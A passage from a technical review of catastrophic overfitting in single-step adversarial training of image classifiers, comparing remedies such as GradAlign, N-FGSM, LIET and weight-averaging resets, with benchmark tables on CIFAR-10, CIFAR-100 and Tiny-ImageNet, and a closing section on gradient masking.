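If low gradient alignment causes the collapse, keeping it high should prevent the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a penalty called GradAlign to the FGSM loss:

$$\lambda\,\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(x),\ \nabla_x\,\ell(x+\eta)\big)\Big)$$

The weight λ sets how strongly training favours aligned gradients. It was 0.2 at a budget of 8/255 and 2 at 16/255. The table gives averages over five 30-epoch runs on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy is accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts.

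| Training | Clean, 8/255 | Robust, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | Robust, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.16% | 0.02% | 73.76% | 0.00% |
| Random-start FGSM | 84.32% | 45.10% | 72.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.00% | 47.58% | 58.46% | 28.88% |
| PGD-10 | 81.88% | 50.04% | 60.28% | 33.24% |

With the GradAlign penalty, training stayed stable even over 200 epochs. Minimising the penalty requires differentiating through a gradient computation, which made training about three times as slow as plain FGSM. At 8/255 the extra time is hard to justify, because PGD-2 reached 48.43% robust accuracy with only 1.5 times as many passes as FGSM. GradAlign is more useful at 16/255, where PGD-2 collapsed in some runs and averaged 9.92%.

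GradAlign's success supports the view that the collapse requires a loss of local linearity, but it doesn't explain why training causes that loss. The later explanations mostly address this question.

### Training only on full-size steps

*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2021) attributes the loss of robustness to the fixed size of the FGSM step. Training uses only images moved the full distance in the attack direction, not images from points in between. The network can therefore reach a low training loss by classifying the full-step images correctly while still making errors halfway along the step. PGD, which takes small steps, finds these errors.

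They call this decision boundary distortion. To measure it, they take the images that the network classifies correctly both unmodified and after a full FGSM step. The distortion is the share of these that the network gets wrong after some smaller step in the same direction. In a 200-epoch run with random-start FGSM, distortion appeared at epoch 22, just as accuracy under PGD-7 collapsed. It disappeared around epoch 45, and robustness came back. The distortion returned around epoch 72, and the network never regained its robustness. Networks trained on multi-step attacks showed no distortion.

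Kim and colleagues therefore choose the perturbation size separately for each image. The trainer computes one FGSM direction, tests a few evenly spaced points along it, and trains on the nearest one that the network misclassifies. With three test points, this gave 32.3% robust accuracy under AutoAttack after 200 epochs, where random-start FGSM gave 0.0%. PGD-7 gave 39.4% but took 11.1 hours, compared with 3.9 for this method. The improvement came from choosing the size per image, not from smaller perturbations alone. When Kim and colleagues ran random-start FGSM with the budget in each epoch set to the average perturbation size of their own method, it still collapsed.

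Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found evidence suggesting that distortion is a symptom of the collapse rather than its cause. They reloaded a network saved just before its collapse at epoch 13 and measured it batch by batch. Accuracy under PGD-10 began to fall after about 140 batches and had reached zero by batch 392. During that period, FGSM steps of every length were losing their effect. Short steps became more damaging than full ones only afterwards, with the worst results at about 20% of the full length. In this run, at least, most of the distortion came after the network had lost its robustness.

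Training with one step of DeepFool, an attack whose step length varies by image, also collapsed, but more slowly, between about epochs 36 and 65. Longer steps remained more damaging than shorter ones throughout, so there was no distortion. Instead, the attack's steps shrank until they were too short to matter. Training can evidently collapse without a fixed step size. In both cases, the one-step attack relies on a local approximation of the network, and that approximation fails.

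### Features in the data

Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, tried to cause the collapse deliberately, at budgets where it doesn't normally occur. They gave each CIFAR-10 class its own simple pattern v(y), with components of +1 and −1, and added it faintly to every image of that class:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \beta\, v(y)$$

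The patterns make classification easy because a network can identify the class from the pattern alone. Whether this is robust depends on the pattern's strength β. If β is well above the budget ε, an attacker can't hide the pattern. If β is well below ε, an attacker can reverse the pattern, and an adversarially trained network doesn't use it. FGSM training at 4/255 and 6/255 worked in both cases, but robust accuracy collapsed to zero when β was close to ε. The same happened on several other data sets and with a wider network.

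Tests on images with the right patterns, no patterns, and patterns from the wrong classes showed what each network had learned. With β at 8/255 and ε at 6/255, the network trained with PGD used both the photographs and the patterns, while the one trained ordinarily used only the patterns. The network trained with FGSM used both until about epoch 8, when it collapsed and began using only the patterns.

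They also tracked how sharply the loss curves around the training images. The curvature rose steeply at first under both PGD and FGSM training. PGD training then brought it under control, while under FGSM it shot up and ended about 100 times higher. From this they infer a sequence of events:

1. To be robust, the network has to combine easy features that an attacker can partly change with harder ones that resist attack.
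2. Combining them requires a more strongly curved function.
3. Once the function is curved enough, FGSM stops finding damaging changes, so the pressure to be robust disappears.
4. The network goes back to relying on the easy features alone.

A control experiment supports the second step. Everything that overlapped with the patterns was first removed from the photographs, so that the network no longer had to combine the two. The curvature stayed low, and none of the settings tried led to a collapse.

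This is the most complete of the explanations because it gives a reason for the curvature to rise. It is weakest when extended from artificial patterns to ordinary photographs. On unaltered CIFAR-10, curvature follows the same course, and removing fine detail from the images raised the robust accuracy of FGSM training at 8/255 from 0.0% to 47.0%. At 16/255, the same filtering didn't help. Fine detail is therefore part of the cause at the usual budget of 8/255, but the experiments don't identify which natural features act like the artificial patterns at larger budgets.

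### A comparison with backdoors

In a backdoor attack, someone adds a small mark, called a trigger, to some training images, and the network learns to respond to the mark instead of the picture. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that FGSM perturbations can work like triggers. The attack uses the correct label to compute each perturbation, so the perturbation may contain information about the label that the network can learn to use. High accuracy under FGSM would then come from that information.

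To test this, they kept a running average of the perturbation direction for each class and added a loss term that pushes individual perturbations away from their class average. This removes any mark that a whole class shares. At a budget of 16/255, random-start FGSM ended with 0.00% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack without the extra term and 21.00% with it.

The result fits the trigger explanation but doesn't establish it, because many quite different penalties also prevent the collapse. Another of their results is evidence against it. Perturbations for different classes were easy to tell apart before the collapse and overlapped almost completely afterwards, but one would expect the opposite if the perturbations had come to act as labels. Zhao and colleagues reply that the class-specific part is small and call the collapse a weak-trigger case.

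Their comparison did show that collapsed networks contained some weights far from their layer's average. Penalizing these outliers kept training stable in all three runs at 16/255. The outliers resemble the four-filter network's noise-sensitive filter, which kept growing after the collapse. One epoch of ordinary training on clean images could also bring a network out of collapse, but the collapse tended to recur once adversarial training resumed.

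In the same paper, GradAlign collapsed in all three runs at 16/255, whereas Andriushchenko and Flammarion had earlier reported a stable 28.88% at that budget. They had found that the collapse returns when λ is too small, so different settings may explain the disagreement.

### Drift along a nearly flat path

Pan asked a different question: where do the weights go during the collapse, and why doesn't training bring them back? Besides the current weights w, the experiments saved a moving average of them, which training updates after every batch:

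$$\bar{w} \leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar{w} + 0.0005\,w$$

The average covers roughly the last 2,000 updates. While the current weights collapsed from 44% to 11% robust accuracy, the averaged weights stayed at 44% to 46%. (Before each test of the averaged weights, Pan recomputed the network's internal normalisation statistics. Without that step they score no better than chance.)

This provides a robust and a collapsed network from the same moment in training, and the weights can be mixed in any proportion:

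$$w(\alpha) = \bar{w} + \alpha\,(w-\bar{w})$$

Pan evaluated networks along the path from the averaged weights (α = 0) to the current weights (α = 1), recomputing the FGSM attack at every point. This was done for 12 pairs, six from before the collapse and six from after it. The training loss varied by at most 7.5% along each path. On the paths from after the collapse, accuracy under PGD-10 fell by 69% to 77% in relative terms, with most of the drop beyond α = 0.6. No loss barrier separated the two networks, and the collapsed one didn't have a better training loss.

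This would explain why training doesn't correct the problem. Gradient descent moves the weights only in directions that lower the loss. If moving the weights along some direction hardly changes the loss, gradient descent does little to move them back, and the randomness of the mini-batches can move them far along it.

The 7.5% figure probably makes the path look somewhat flatter than it is. Training used strong label smoothing, which trains the network to be only moderately confident in the correct class. If the measured loss includes the smoothing, it can't go below about 1.4 even for a perfect fit, while guessing gives 2.3. A change of 7.5% is then about a sixth of the range between those values, which is still small next to the loss of robustness.

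The random-drift account has bigger problems. Pan states informally that unbiased random drift grows over time in the current weights but shrinks in their average. These can't both be true of the same process. If the drift builds up from independent random steps, the average drifts too, only with a delay. The benchmark by Pan and Yao shows this delay. In 11 CIFAR-10 runs that collapsed, the averaged weights collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four runs and did not collapse within the 100 epochs in the other seven.

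Pan also says that the drift in plain FGSM training has a steady direction rather than a random one, even though the flat paths come from the same kind of training. Something must be producing that direction, and the curvature and features that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues describe are a plausible candidate. The two explanations fit together reasonably well, since the curvature and features would push training toward the collapsed state and the flat paths explain why nothing opposes that movement.

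The damage is also spread across many weights. Pan restored the values that weight blocks had before robustness was lost, choosing the fifth of the blocks that had changed most. Accuracy under PGD-10 rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% originally.

### Resetting to the averaged weights

If the averaged weights stay robust during a collapse, the trainer can simply go back to them. Pan's guard works as follows:

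1. After each epoch, measure the current network's accuracy under PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images.
2. Compare it with the best value so far.
3. If it is more than 8 points lower, replace the current weights with the averaged ones.
4. Wait at least three epochs before another reset, and make no more than five in a run.

The threshold lies between the accuracy drops seen in healthy runs and those seen in collapsing ones. Over 600 healthy epochs, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while the first bad epoch of every collapse was at least 9.6 points below. Prompt action matters. One run reached 50.61% under AutoAttack with a threshold of 8 points. With a threshold of 10, the guard reacted an epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and the run ended at 7.94%.

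The guard is part of a larger method. Its loss combines three terms:

$$\mathrm{CE}(z_c, y) + \frac{\gamma}{B}\,\|Z_c - Z_a\|_* + m\,\|z_c - z_a\|_2^2$$

The first term is the usual classification loss on the clean image, with outputs $z_c$. The last term penalises any difference between $z_c$ and the outputs $z_a$ for the attacked image. The middle term penalises these differences across a whole mini-batch of B images, using the sum of the singular values of the matrix of differences. Each update needs three forward passes, and a full run took 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the best cheaper methods and about 2 hours for PGD training.

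Robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was as follows. The other results are those from Pan and Yao's benchmark.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan's method with guard | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |
| Best other single-step method | 50.10% | 26.64% | 19.88% |
| PGD training with averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |

These are the best single-step results on all three data sets, and they match or slightly beat PGD training with about half the compute. But the guard made no resets in these CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet runs, so those results come from the loss alone.

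On CIFAR-10, the method without the guard collapsed in two of four runs, to about 7.5%. With the guard, none of the four runs collapsed, but the guard triggered resets in only one of them, three or four times (the paper gives both numbers). In the other collapsed run, the model lost its robustness on test images while its accuracy on the held-out images stayed high, which the guard can't detect. The guarded run with the same random seed avoided collapse without any resets, probably by luck, since Pan notes that small changes to the procedure alter which seeds collapse. Four runs without a collapse are statistically compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

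The reset clearly worked in the run that needed it. A reset at a fixed epoch, without any monitoring, also worked for the same seed, giving 49.99%. This suggests that the benefit comes from the averaged weights and that monitoring only helps with the timing. Pulling the weights gently toward their average throughout training was less reliable, failing in one of five runs, and a stronger pull ruined training.

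The guard is a safeguard for methods that are already fairly stable. It can't prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, because the averaged weights eventually collapse too. The guarded run reached 38.34%, about what the benchmark reports for plain FGSM with averaged weights and no guard. Without the limit of five resets, the guard triggered 68 times in 100 epochs.

### How early the collapse can come

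The studies report very different onsets. The table is in rough order of the epoch in which robustness first disappeared.

| Study | Data | Training attack | ε | Planned epochs | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion | ImageNet | Random-start FGSM | 6/255 | – | about 3 |
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion | CIFAR-10, four filters | FGSM | 10/255 | 30 | about 6 |
| Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues | CIFAR-10 with added patterns | FGSM | 6/255 | – | about 8 |
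| Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli | CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 8/255 | 200 | 13 |
| Zhao and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Random-start FGSM | apparently 16/255 | – | 13 |
| Pan | CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 8/255 | 100 | 19 to 21 |
| Kim and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Random-start FGSM | 8/255 | 200 | 22, and for good at about 72 |
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion | CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 8/255 | 30 | about 23 |
| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Random-start FGSM | 8/255 | 30 | about 26, in one of two runs |
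| Kim and colleagues | Tiny ImageNet | Random-start FGSM | 8/255 | 200 | after 49 |
| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Random-start FGSM | 8/255 | 100 | by 70 in all 25 runs |

Collapse seems to happen earlier with larger perturbation budgets. On CIFAR-10, random-start FGSM usually stays robust for 30 epochs at 8/255, but at 10/255 it had collapsed by the end of runs of that length, and in a run that appears to have used 16/255 it collapsed at epoch 13. None of these studies varied only the budget and recorded the onset each time, so their results don't give a reliable relationship between the two.

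The earliest onset in the table is epoch 3 on ImageNet, but three epochs of ImageNet cover 3.8 million images, the same number as 77 epochs of CIFAR-10. The result is also odd because a random start normally helps. Here, FGSM with a random start ended at 0.1% robust accuracy, while plain FGSM at the same budget did not collapse and reached 20.6%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not have the computing power to repeat the experiment with other seeds.

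Collapse seems unlikely within a single epoch on CIFAR-10 from random weights. In Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's run, it began after roughly 2,500 weight updates, and one epoch in mini-batches of 128 has only 391. Gradient alignment also starts high, so FGSM is an accurate attack early in training. These studies report no collapse in the first epoch, but they didn't test complete one-epoch runs.

Schedules of 10 to 15 epochs are less safe. On SVHN, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained for only 15 epochs and raised the perturbation budget gradually over the first five. Both plain and random-start FGSM still averaged practically no robustness over five runs at 8/255, though they worked about as well as PGD training at 4/255 and below.

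A short run may also collapse before the epoch at which a longer run did. Li and colleagues suspect that a low learning rate makes collapse more likely, and in the 30-epoch runs above it came while the rate was falling. A shorter schedule reaches that phase sooner. Their 25 long runs all collapsed, though they used the same training attack that gives good results in 15 epochs, so the short schedule evidently doesn't remove the cause. Training a 15-epoch network further with the same attack may therefore bring it closer to collapse.

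The same caution applies to adversarial fine-tuning with FGSM. The guarantee of high initial alignment assumes random weights, so it doesn't cover a network that has already been trained. One epoch on ImageNet also takes about 10,000 updates, four times as many as Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's network had received when it collapsed. The CLIP encoders fine-tuned for one or two epochs were trained against attacks with at least two steps and budgets of 4/255 or less, which should make a collapse much less likely.

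## Which remedies for the collapse hold up in fair comparison?

Remedies for catastrophic overfitting keep the fast single-step attack but change another part of the method, such as where the step starts or the training loss. At the usual perturbation budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best remedies come within half a point of a good PGD baseline in less than half the training time. Fewer remedies work on harder data sets, at larger budgets or with every random seed.

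### Stronger noise without clipping

Random-start FGSM fits both the noise and the attack inside the perturbation budget, so stronger noise leaves less room for the attack. de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, treated the noise as a change to the training image instead, like a random crop, and attacked the noisy image. Their method, N-FGSM, works as follows:

1. Draw each component of the noise η uniformly between −k and k, usually with k = 2ε.
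2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + η.
3. Move each component by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Update the weights on the result, without clipping.

At a budget of 8/255, a colour value can therefore move by up to 24/255 in training. Clipping the change to the budget would undo much of the attack. For example, if the noise raises a value by 16/255 and FGSM then lowers it by 8/255, it ends 8/255 above the original. If FGSM instead raises it by 8/255, it ends 24/255 above, and clipping brings it back to 8/255 above, so the gradient has no effect on the result.

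The noise itself seems to prevent the collapse. When de Jorge and colleagues lengthened the step without adding noise, robust accuracy was zero. With noise of size ε, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.68%, but a step of 1.5ε gave zero again. These results count against Andriushchenko and Flammarion's view that a random start helps by shortening the perturbation, since a typical N-FGSM perturbation is about one and a half times as long as a plain FGSM one.

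After 30 epochs on CIFAR-10, N-FGSM reached 48.12% robust accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts. Random-start FGSM reached 46.08%. GradAlign, which penalizes misaligned gradients, reached 48.14% but took about three times as long.

On ImageNet at 6/255, robust accuracy was 17.12% with N-FGSM, 16.49% with random-start FGSM and 0.08% with plain FGSM. But Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found at the same budget that random-start FGSM collapsed and plain FGSM did not, so a single ImageNet run seems to be weak evidence about which method is safe.

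### Starting from earlier perturbations

FGSM-PGI, also from 2022, starts its single-step attack from perturbations made earlier in training. According to *SORA*, reusing them makes the attack stronger, much as in ATTA. The method also adds a penalty that, according to Pan, limits how far the network's output may move between the starting point and the finished attack. If the output changes sharply over that short distance, the single step poorly predicts what a stronger attack could do.

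FGSM-PGI needs much more memory than N-FGSM. On Tiny-ImageNet, Pan and Yao measured 18.57 GB for FGSM-PGI and 4.56 GB for N-FGSM. Like ATTA, FGSM-PGI would lose part of its benefit in a single epoch.

### Penalties on uneven outputs and curved loss

The middle term in Pan's loss comes from NuAT (2021) and penalizes the singular values of a mini-batch's matrix of output differences. This matrix has one row per image and one column per class.

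A small example shows what the penalty measures. Suppose there are two images and two classes. If the attack changes the outputs by (3, 0) for both images, the sum of the singular values is about 4.2. If it changes them by (3, 0) for one and (0, 3) for the other, the sum is 6, although the changes are equally large. The penalty therefore falls most heavily on changes that differ from image to image. (Pan describes it as a penalty on changes concentrated in a few directions, which is the reverse.)

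ELLE (2024) penalises curvature in the loss. It picks two random points $x_1$ and $x_2$ within the budget and a point between them, and computes

$$\ell\big(a x_1+(1-a)x_2\big)-a\,\ell(x_1)-(1-a)\,\ell(x_2)$$

where a is between 0 and 1. This is zero if the loss is linear. If the loss is 1 at one point and 2 at the other, it should be 1.5 halfway between. A value of 3 would reveal a bump that a single full-size step could miss. ELLE has the same aim as GradAlign but doesn't have to differentiate through a gradient, which makes it about twice as fast.

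### Removing label information

*Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* starts from the same idea as Zhao and colleagues' comparison with backdoors, that a network can infer an image's label from its FGSM perturbation. The paper reports that after a collapse, adding a perturbation computed for one image to another can make the network more likely to assign the first image's label to the second.

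The paper's method, LIET, tries to make that information useless:

1. For each class, compute the FGSM perturbation of a plain grey image labelled as that class. With no picture present, the result mostly reflects the label.
2. For each training image, add or subtract its class's pattern, with equal probability.
3. Compute the gradient there, take one FGSM step, and clip to the budget.
4. Update the weights on the result, with a penalty on the difference between the outputs for the clean and attacked images.

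Because the sign is random, the pattern is as likely to point away from the correct label as toward it. LIET recomputes the patterns every ten mini-batches on CIFAR-10, so it could run in a single epoch. It also uses label smoothing that spreads the remaining confidence unevenly over the wrong classes.

### Losses borrowed from certified training

An attack finds one damaging change and can miss a worse one, so the loss it finds is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Certified training uses an upper bound instead. The method that takes the least compute is interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes a range of values through the network.

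Suppose a unit computes 2a − 3b, and the budget allows a to vary from 0.4 to 0.6 and b from 0.1 to 0.3. Its output lies between 2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.1 and 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.9. The next layer takes this range as its input. If the correct class has the highest score at the last layer even in the worst case, no permitted change can alter the answer. The ranges are usually much too wide, because each layer combines extremes that may never occur together.

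De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, asked whether these bounds could prevent catastrophic overfitting. Their main method, Exp-IBP, multiplies the two losses:

$$L = L_{\text{attack}}^{\,1-\alpha}\; L_{\text{IBP}}^{\,\alpha}$$

The usual alternative is a weighted sum, which works badly in deep networks because the IBP loss starts out enormous. If the attack loss is 2, the IBP loss is 10¹⁰ and α is 0.1, the weighted sum is about a billion, while the product is about 19. Another method, ForwAbs, penalises a rough estimate of how wide the ranges become. It needs one extra forward pass, compared with about two for IBP.

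In 30-epoch runs with plain FGSM, all of these methods could prevent the collapse on CIFAR-10, even at 24/255, where FGSM alone lost robustness by epoch 3. De Palma and colleagues also trained a small seven-layer network for 160 epochs, using N-FGSM as the attack for ForwAbs. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
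|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.76% | 7.13% | 0.23% | 0.02% |
| ForwAbs | 37.92% | 17.61% | 14.39% | 4.31% |
| IBP alone, no attack | 29.43% | 21.72% | 16.73% | 3.78% |
| PGD-5 | 37.32% | 18.19% | 11.47% | 5.52% |
| PGD-10 | 40.14% | 21.13% | 15.14% | 6.15% |

N-FGSM evidently delays the collapse to larger budgets but does not rule it out. IBP alone beat PGD-10 at the two larger budgets, but 16.73% is not far above the 10% expected from guessing. At 8/255, IBP was nearly 11 points worse than PGD-10, and ForwAbs added almost nothing to N-FGSM. Certified losses also did poorly on CIFAR-100, where ELLE was clearly more robust at every budget in a separate 30-epoch comparison. Certified losses are therefore mainly useful for large budgets on easy data sets.

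### The benchmark

Many of the comparisons come from researchers who invented one of the methods compared. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023), for example, compares more than ten fast methods and reports that its own does best. Pan and Yao also have a stake in the outcome, since they helped invent LIET and three other methods in their benchmark. But they held constant most of the choices that could favour one method, and they released their code and results.

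The comparison covers 21 reimplemented training methods, including two versions of PGD training. Every method used the same small residual network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a closely related one on Tiny-ImageNet. Each run lasted 100 epochs and used no extra data. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 over three seeds.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Seconds, CIFAR-10 |
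|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 26.90 ± 0.17% | 19.77 ± 0.16% | 7,027 |
| PGD | 44.33 ± 0.08% | 21.44 ± 0.23% | 17.04 ± 0.08% | 6,954 |
| NuAT | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 14.41 ± 3.29% | 10.20 ± 0.44% | 2,937 |
| LIET | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 26.64 ± 0.13% | 19.88 ± 0.09% | 2,605 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89 ± 0.08% | 26.29 ± 0.16% | 19.55 ± 0.11% | 2,647 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.64 ± 0.38% | 26.20 ± 0.26% | 18.74 ± 0.11% | 1,824 |
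| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 25.37 ± 0.14% | 17.87 ± 0.19% | 5,612 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 24.86 ± 0.46% | 18.79 ± 0.08% | 1,941 |
| Random-start FGSM | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 21.42 ± 2.24% | 16.33 ± 0.67% | 1,902 |
| Plain FGSM | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 16.62 ± 0.54% | 14.87 ± 3.77% | 1,996 |
| ELLE | 32.46 ± 25.27% | 21.21 ± 2.37% | 18.81 ± 0.21% | 2,943 |

NuAT, LIET and FGSM-PGI are practically tied on CIFAR-10. LIET and FGSM-PGI also do well on the harder data sets, but NuAT does not. FGSM-RS-CS, a variant of random-start FGSM designed for smoother convergence, is the fastest method and beats N-FGSM on both CIFAR data sets. On Tiny-ImageNet, GradAlign took longer than PGD training (35,944 seconds versus 28,575), while LIET took 11,463 seconds.

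NuAT's failure on the harder data sets may come from its settings. Pan used the same kind of penalty and found that a weight suited to CIFAR-10 ruined training on other data sets. On CIFAR-100, reducing the weight from 4 to 1 raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 11.2% to about 26%. An earlier comparison by LIET's inventors gave NuAT 19.55% on Tiny-ImageNet, almost twice its benchmark score. The benchmark measures particular configurations, so better tuning could change some of the rankings.

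The successful methods seem to produce similar networks. Pan compared 16 networks that hadn't collapsed and found that mostly the same images were hard for each to defend, with an average rank correlation of 0.82.

### Which version of PGD?

Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or beat PGD training. On CIFAR-10, LIET beats plain PGD by 5.7 points but trails PGD with weight averaging by 0.5. No fast method in the benchmark beats PGD with weight averaging on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. On Tiny-ImageNet, LIET leads it by 0.11 points, less than the variation between seeds.

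PGD with weight averaging is the fairer baseline. Pan and Yao write that they applied weight averaging to every method, yet they list PGD both with and without it. Plain PGD appears to be the only exception, since it used about 0.09 GB less memory than any other method on each data set, as expected without a second copy of the weights. Comparing fast methods with plain PGD therefore also credits them with the effect of weight averaging.

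Plain PGD also scored unusually low in this benchmark. It reached 48.35% under PGD-10, whereas Rice and colleagues got 53.3% from a similar network by stopping early. LIET's inventors had earlier measured 48.68% under AutoAttack for PGD training without averaging, over four points above the benchmark's figure. Compared with that earlier result, LIET would score 1.3 points higher and N-FGSM 0.9 points lower.

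### Variation between seeds

ELLE's standard deviation of 25.27 points almost certainly means that one of its three runs failed. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would give the reported mean and deviation. The figures for random-start FGSM would fit two runs near 46% and one near 37%. The average is not very informative for either method, because someone who trains a single network gets the result of one run.

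Stability on one data set also doesn't guarantee stability on another. N-AAER, which adds a penalty on abnormal adversarial examples to N-FGSM, scored 47.38 ± 0.18% on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, it scored 8.74 ± 11.65% in the released results that Pan lists.

A small deviation doesn't prove that training was stable, either. Plain FGSM varied by only 0.30 points on CIFAR-10, although it is the method most prone to collapse. Weight averaging and checkpoint selection can preserve a robust network from before the collapse, so the final score may not reveal it. Pan analysed 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs from a total of 63. Averaging gave less protection on CIFAR-100, where the averaged weights also collapsed, 1 to 29 epochs later, in all nine runs that Pan could analyse.

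### Larger budgets and wider networks

The benchmark uses only one perturbation budget, and some of its best methods fail at larger ones. The LIET paper reports results for the same type of network trained for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 at 16/255. Under AutoAttack, LIET reached 25.22% accuracy, PGD with weight averaging 25.09% and N-FGSM 22.50%. NuAT and FGSM-PGI both fell to about 0.1%, although they had been level with LIET at 8/255.

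Some methods also did badly on wider networks. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, FGSM-PGI fell from 26% to 1.54% with a wide network and NuAT scored 12.84%, while N-FGSM and LIET both stayed above 27%. These were single runs by the inventors of one of the methods, so small differences mean little, but FGSM-PGI's drop is hard to dismiss. N-FGSM also needed some adjustment for wide networks, as de Jorge and colleagues had to double its noise on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 and shorten its step on SVHN at 10/255 and 12/255.

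On this evidence, LIET and N-FGSM are the most dependable of these methods. LIET produces more robust models, while N-FGSM is simpler and takes about three-quarters as long to train.

### Short schedules

The benchmark shows how cheap attacks perform over 100 epochs, and its ranking may not apply to short schedules.

For N-FGSM, de Jorge and colleagues compared the two directly. They used the 30-epoch schedule and the longer one that Rice and colleagues had used to study robust overfitting:

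| Schedule | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 epochs, final network | 80.58% | 48.12% |
| Long, best checkpoint | 80.8% | 48.48% |
| Long, final network | 83.18% | 36.56% |

N-FGSM didn't collapse on either schedule, and the extra epochs raised its best score by less than half a point. Continuing to the end of the long schedule lowered the score by almost 12 points through robust overfitting.

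Part of the ranking seems to hold after 30 epochs, when N-FGSM and GradAlign were level with each other and ahead of random-start FGSM, as they are after 100 epochs. The benchmark doesn't show how LIET, NuAT and FGSM-PGI would rank after 5 to 30 epochs.

Some remedies work in short runs but fail in long ones. Random-start FGSM is the clearest case. It usually avoids collapse for 15 to 30 epochs on CIFAR-10, but it collapsed in all 25 of Li and colleagues' 100-epoch runs. ELLE may be another case. It did well in De Palma and colleagues' 30-epoch experiments but seems to have failed in one of the benchmark's three CIFAR-10 runs. The budgets and settings differed, though, so the longer schedule may not be the reason.

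The benchmark also doesn't compare many epochs of a fast attack with fewer epochs of a strong one. At its measured speeds, 28 epochs of PGD training would take as long as 100 epochs of N-FGSM. Earlier results suggest that the shorter PGD run could be competitive. Wong and colleagues reached 50.69% with 40 epochs of PGD-7, or 320 passes per example. That is two points more than N-FGSM's best score on the long schedule, with the same type of network and a test attack of the same strength. Neither result used weight averaging, which could help one method more than the other.

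Collapse is unlikely in a single epoch on CIFAR-10, so a remedy that takes extra computation is less useful. N-FGSM takes no more computation than random-start FGSM and can run unchanged. Weight averaging would need a different setting, because at the benchmark's decay rate of 0.9995, an average that starts from the random initial weights would still be 82% initial weights after the 391 updates of one epoch, compared with about 5% after 15 epochs.

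## How can hidden weakness to stronger attacks be found?

A network may withstand an attack because no permitted change to the input fools it, or because the attack misses the changes that do. The measured robust accuracy is the same in both cases. When the attack misses them because the network's gradients are a poor guide to those changes, this is called gradient masking, and single-step training is especially prone to it. To tell real robustness from masking, a tester has to try attacks that fail in different ways or, for very small networks, prove that no successful change exists.

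### A one-dimensional example

Suppose an attacker may shift a single input value by up to 8 in either direction. The table gives the loss of a two-class network at several shifts, and the loss changes linearly between those shifts.

| Shift | −8 to −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

With two classes, the network is wrong whenever the loss exceeds 0.69, so it misclassifies the input at shifts between about 1 and 6. The loss rises at a shift of zero, so FGSM takes the full step to 8. The loss there is 0.3, lower than on the unaltered input, so FGSM finds no error. PGD with steps of 2 finds an error on its first step, at a shift of 2.

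PGD can fail on this network too. If it starts at −5, where the loss is flat, the gradient is zero and the attack never moves. A random start lands on the flat stretch 7 times in 16. Ten independent starts would all land there only about once in 4,000 attempts, so testers restart PGD from several random points.

### Why single-step training produces masking

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained how training can lead to a loss like this. In FGSM training, the loss is low either when no permitted change does damage or when damaging changes exist but FGSM can't find them. A flexible enough network can reach either state, and the training objective doesn't favour the first over the second, which they called a degenerate minimum.

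They found it in an ImageNet network trained on one-step attacks at a budget of 16/256. The network misclassified 22.0% of clean images. Its error rate under attack depended heavily on how they computed the attack:

| Attack | Error rate |
|---|---|
| One step, using the network's own gradient | 26.6% |
| One step, computed on a different, ordinary network | 36.3% |
| Two steps, using the network's own gradient | 58.3% |
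| A random step, then one gradient step | 64.8% |

An attack computed on another network was stronger here than one computed on the network itself, although it should have been weaker. A random step followed by one gradient step also did more damage than two gradient steps, so a random direction was a better first step than the gradient at the original image. The gradients were larger on average than an ordinary network's, which suggests that the loss curved sharply close to the images.

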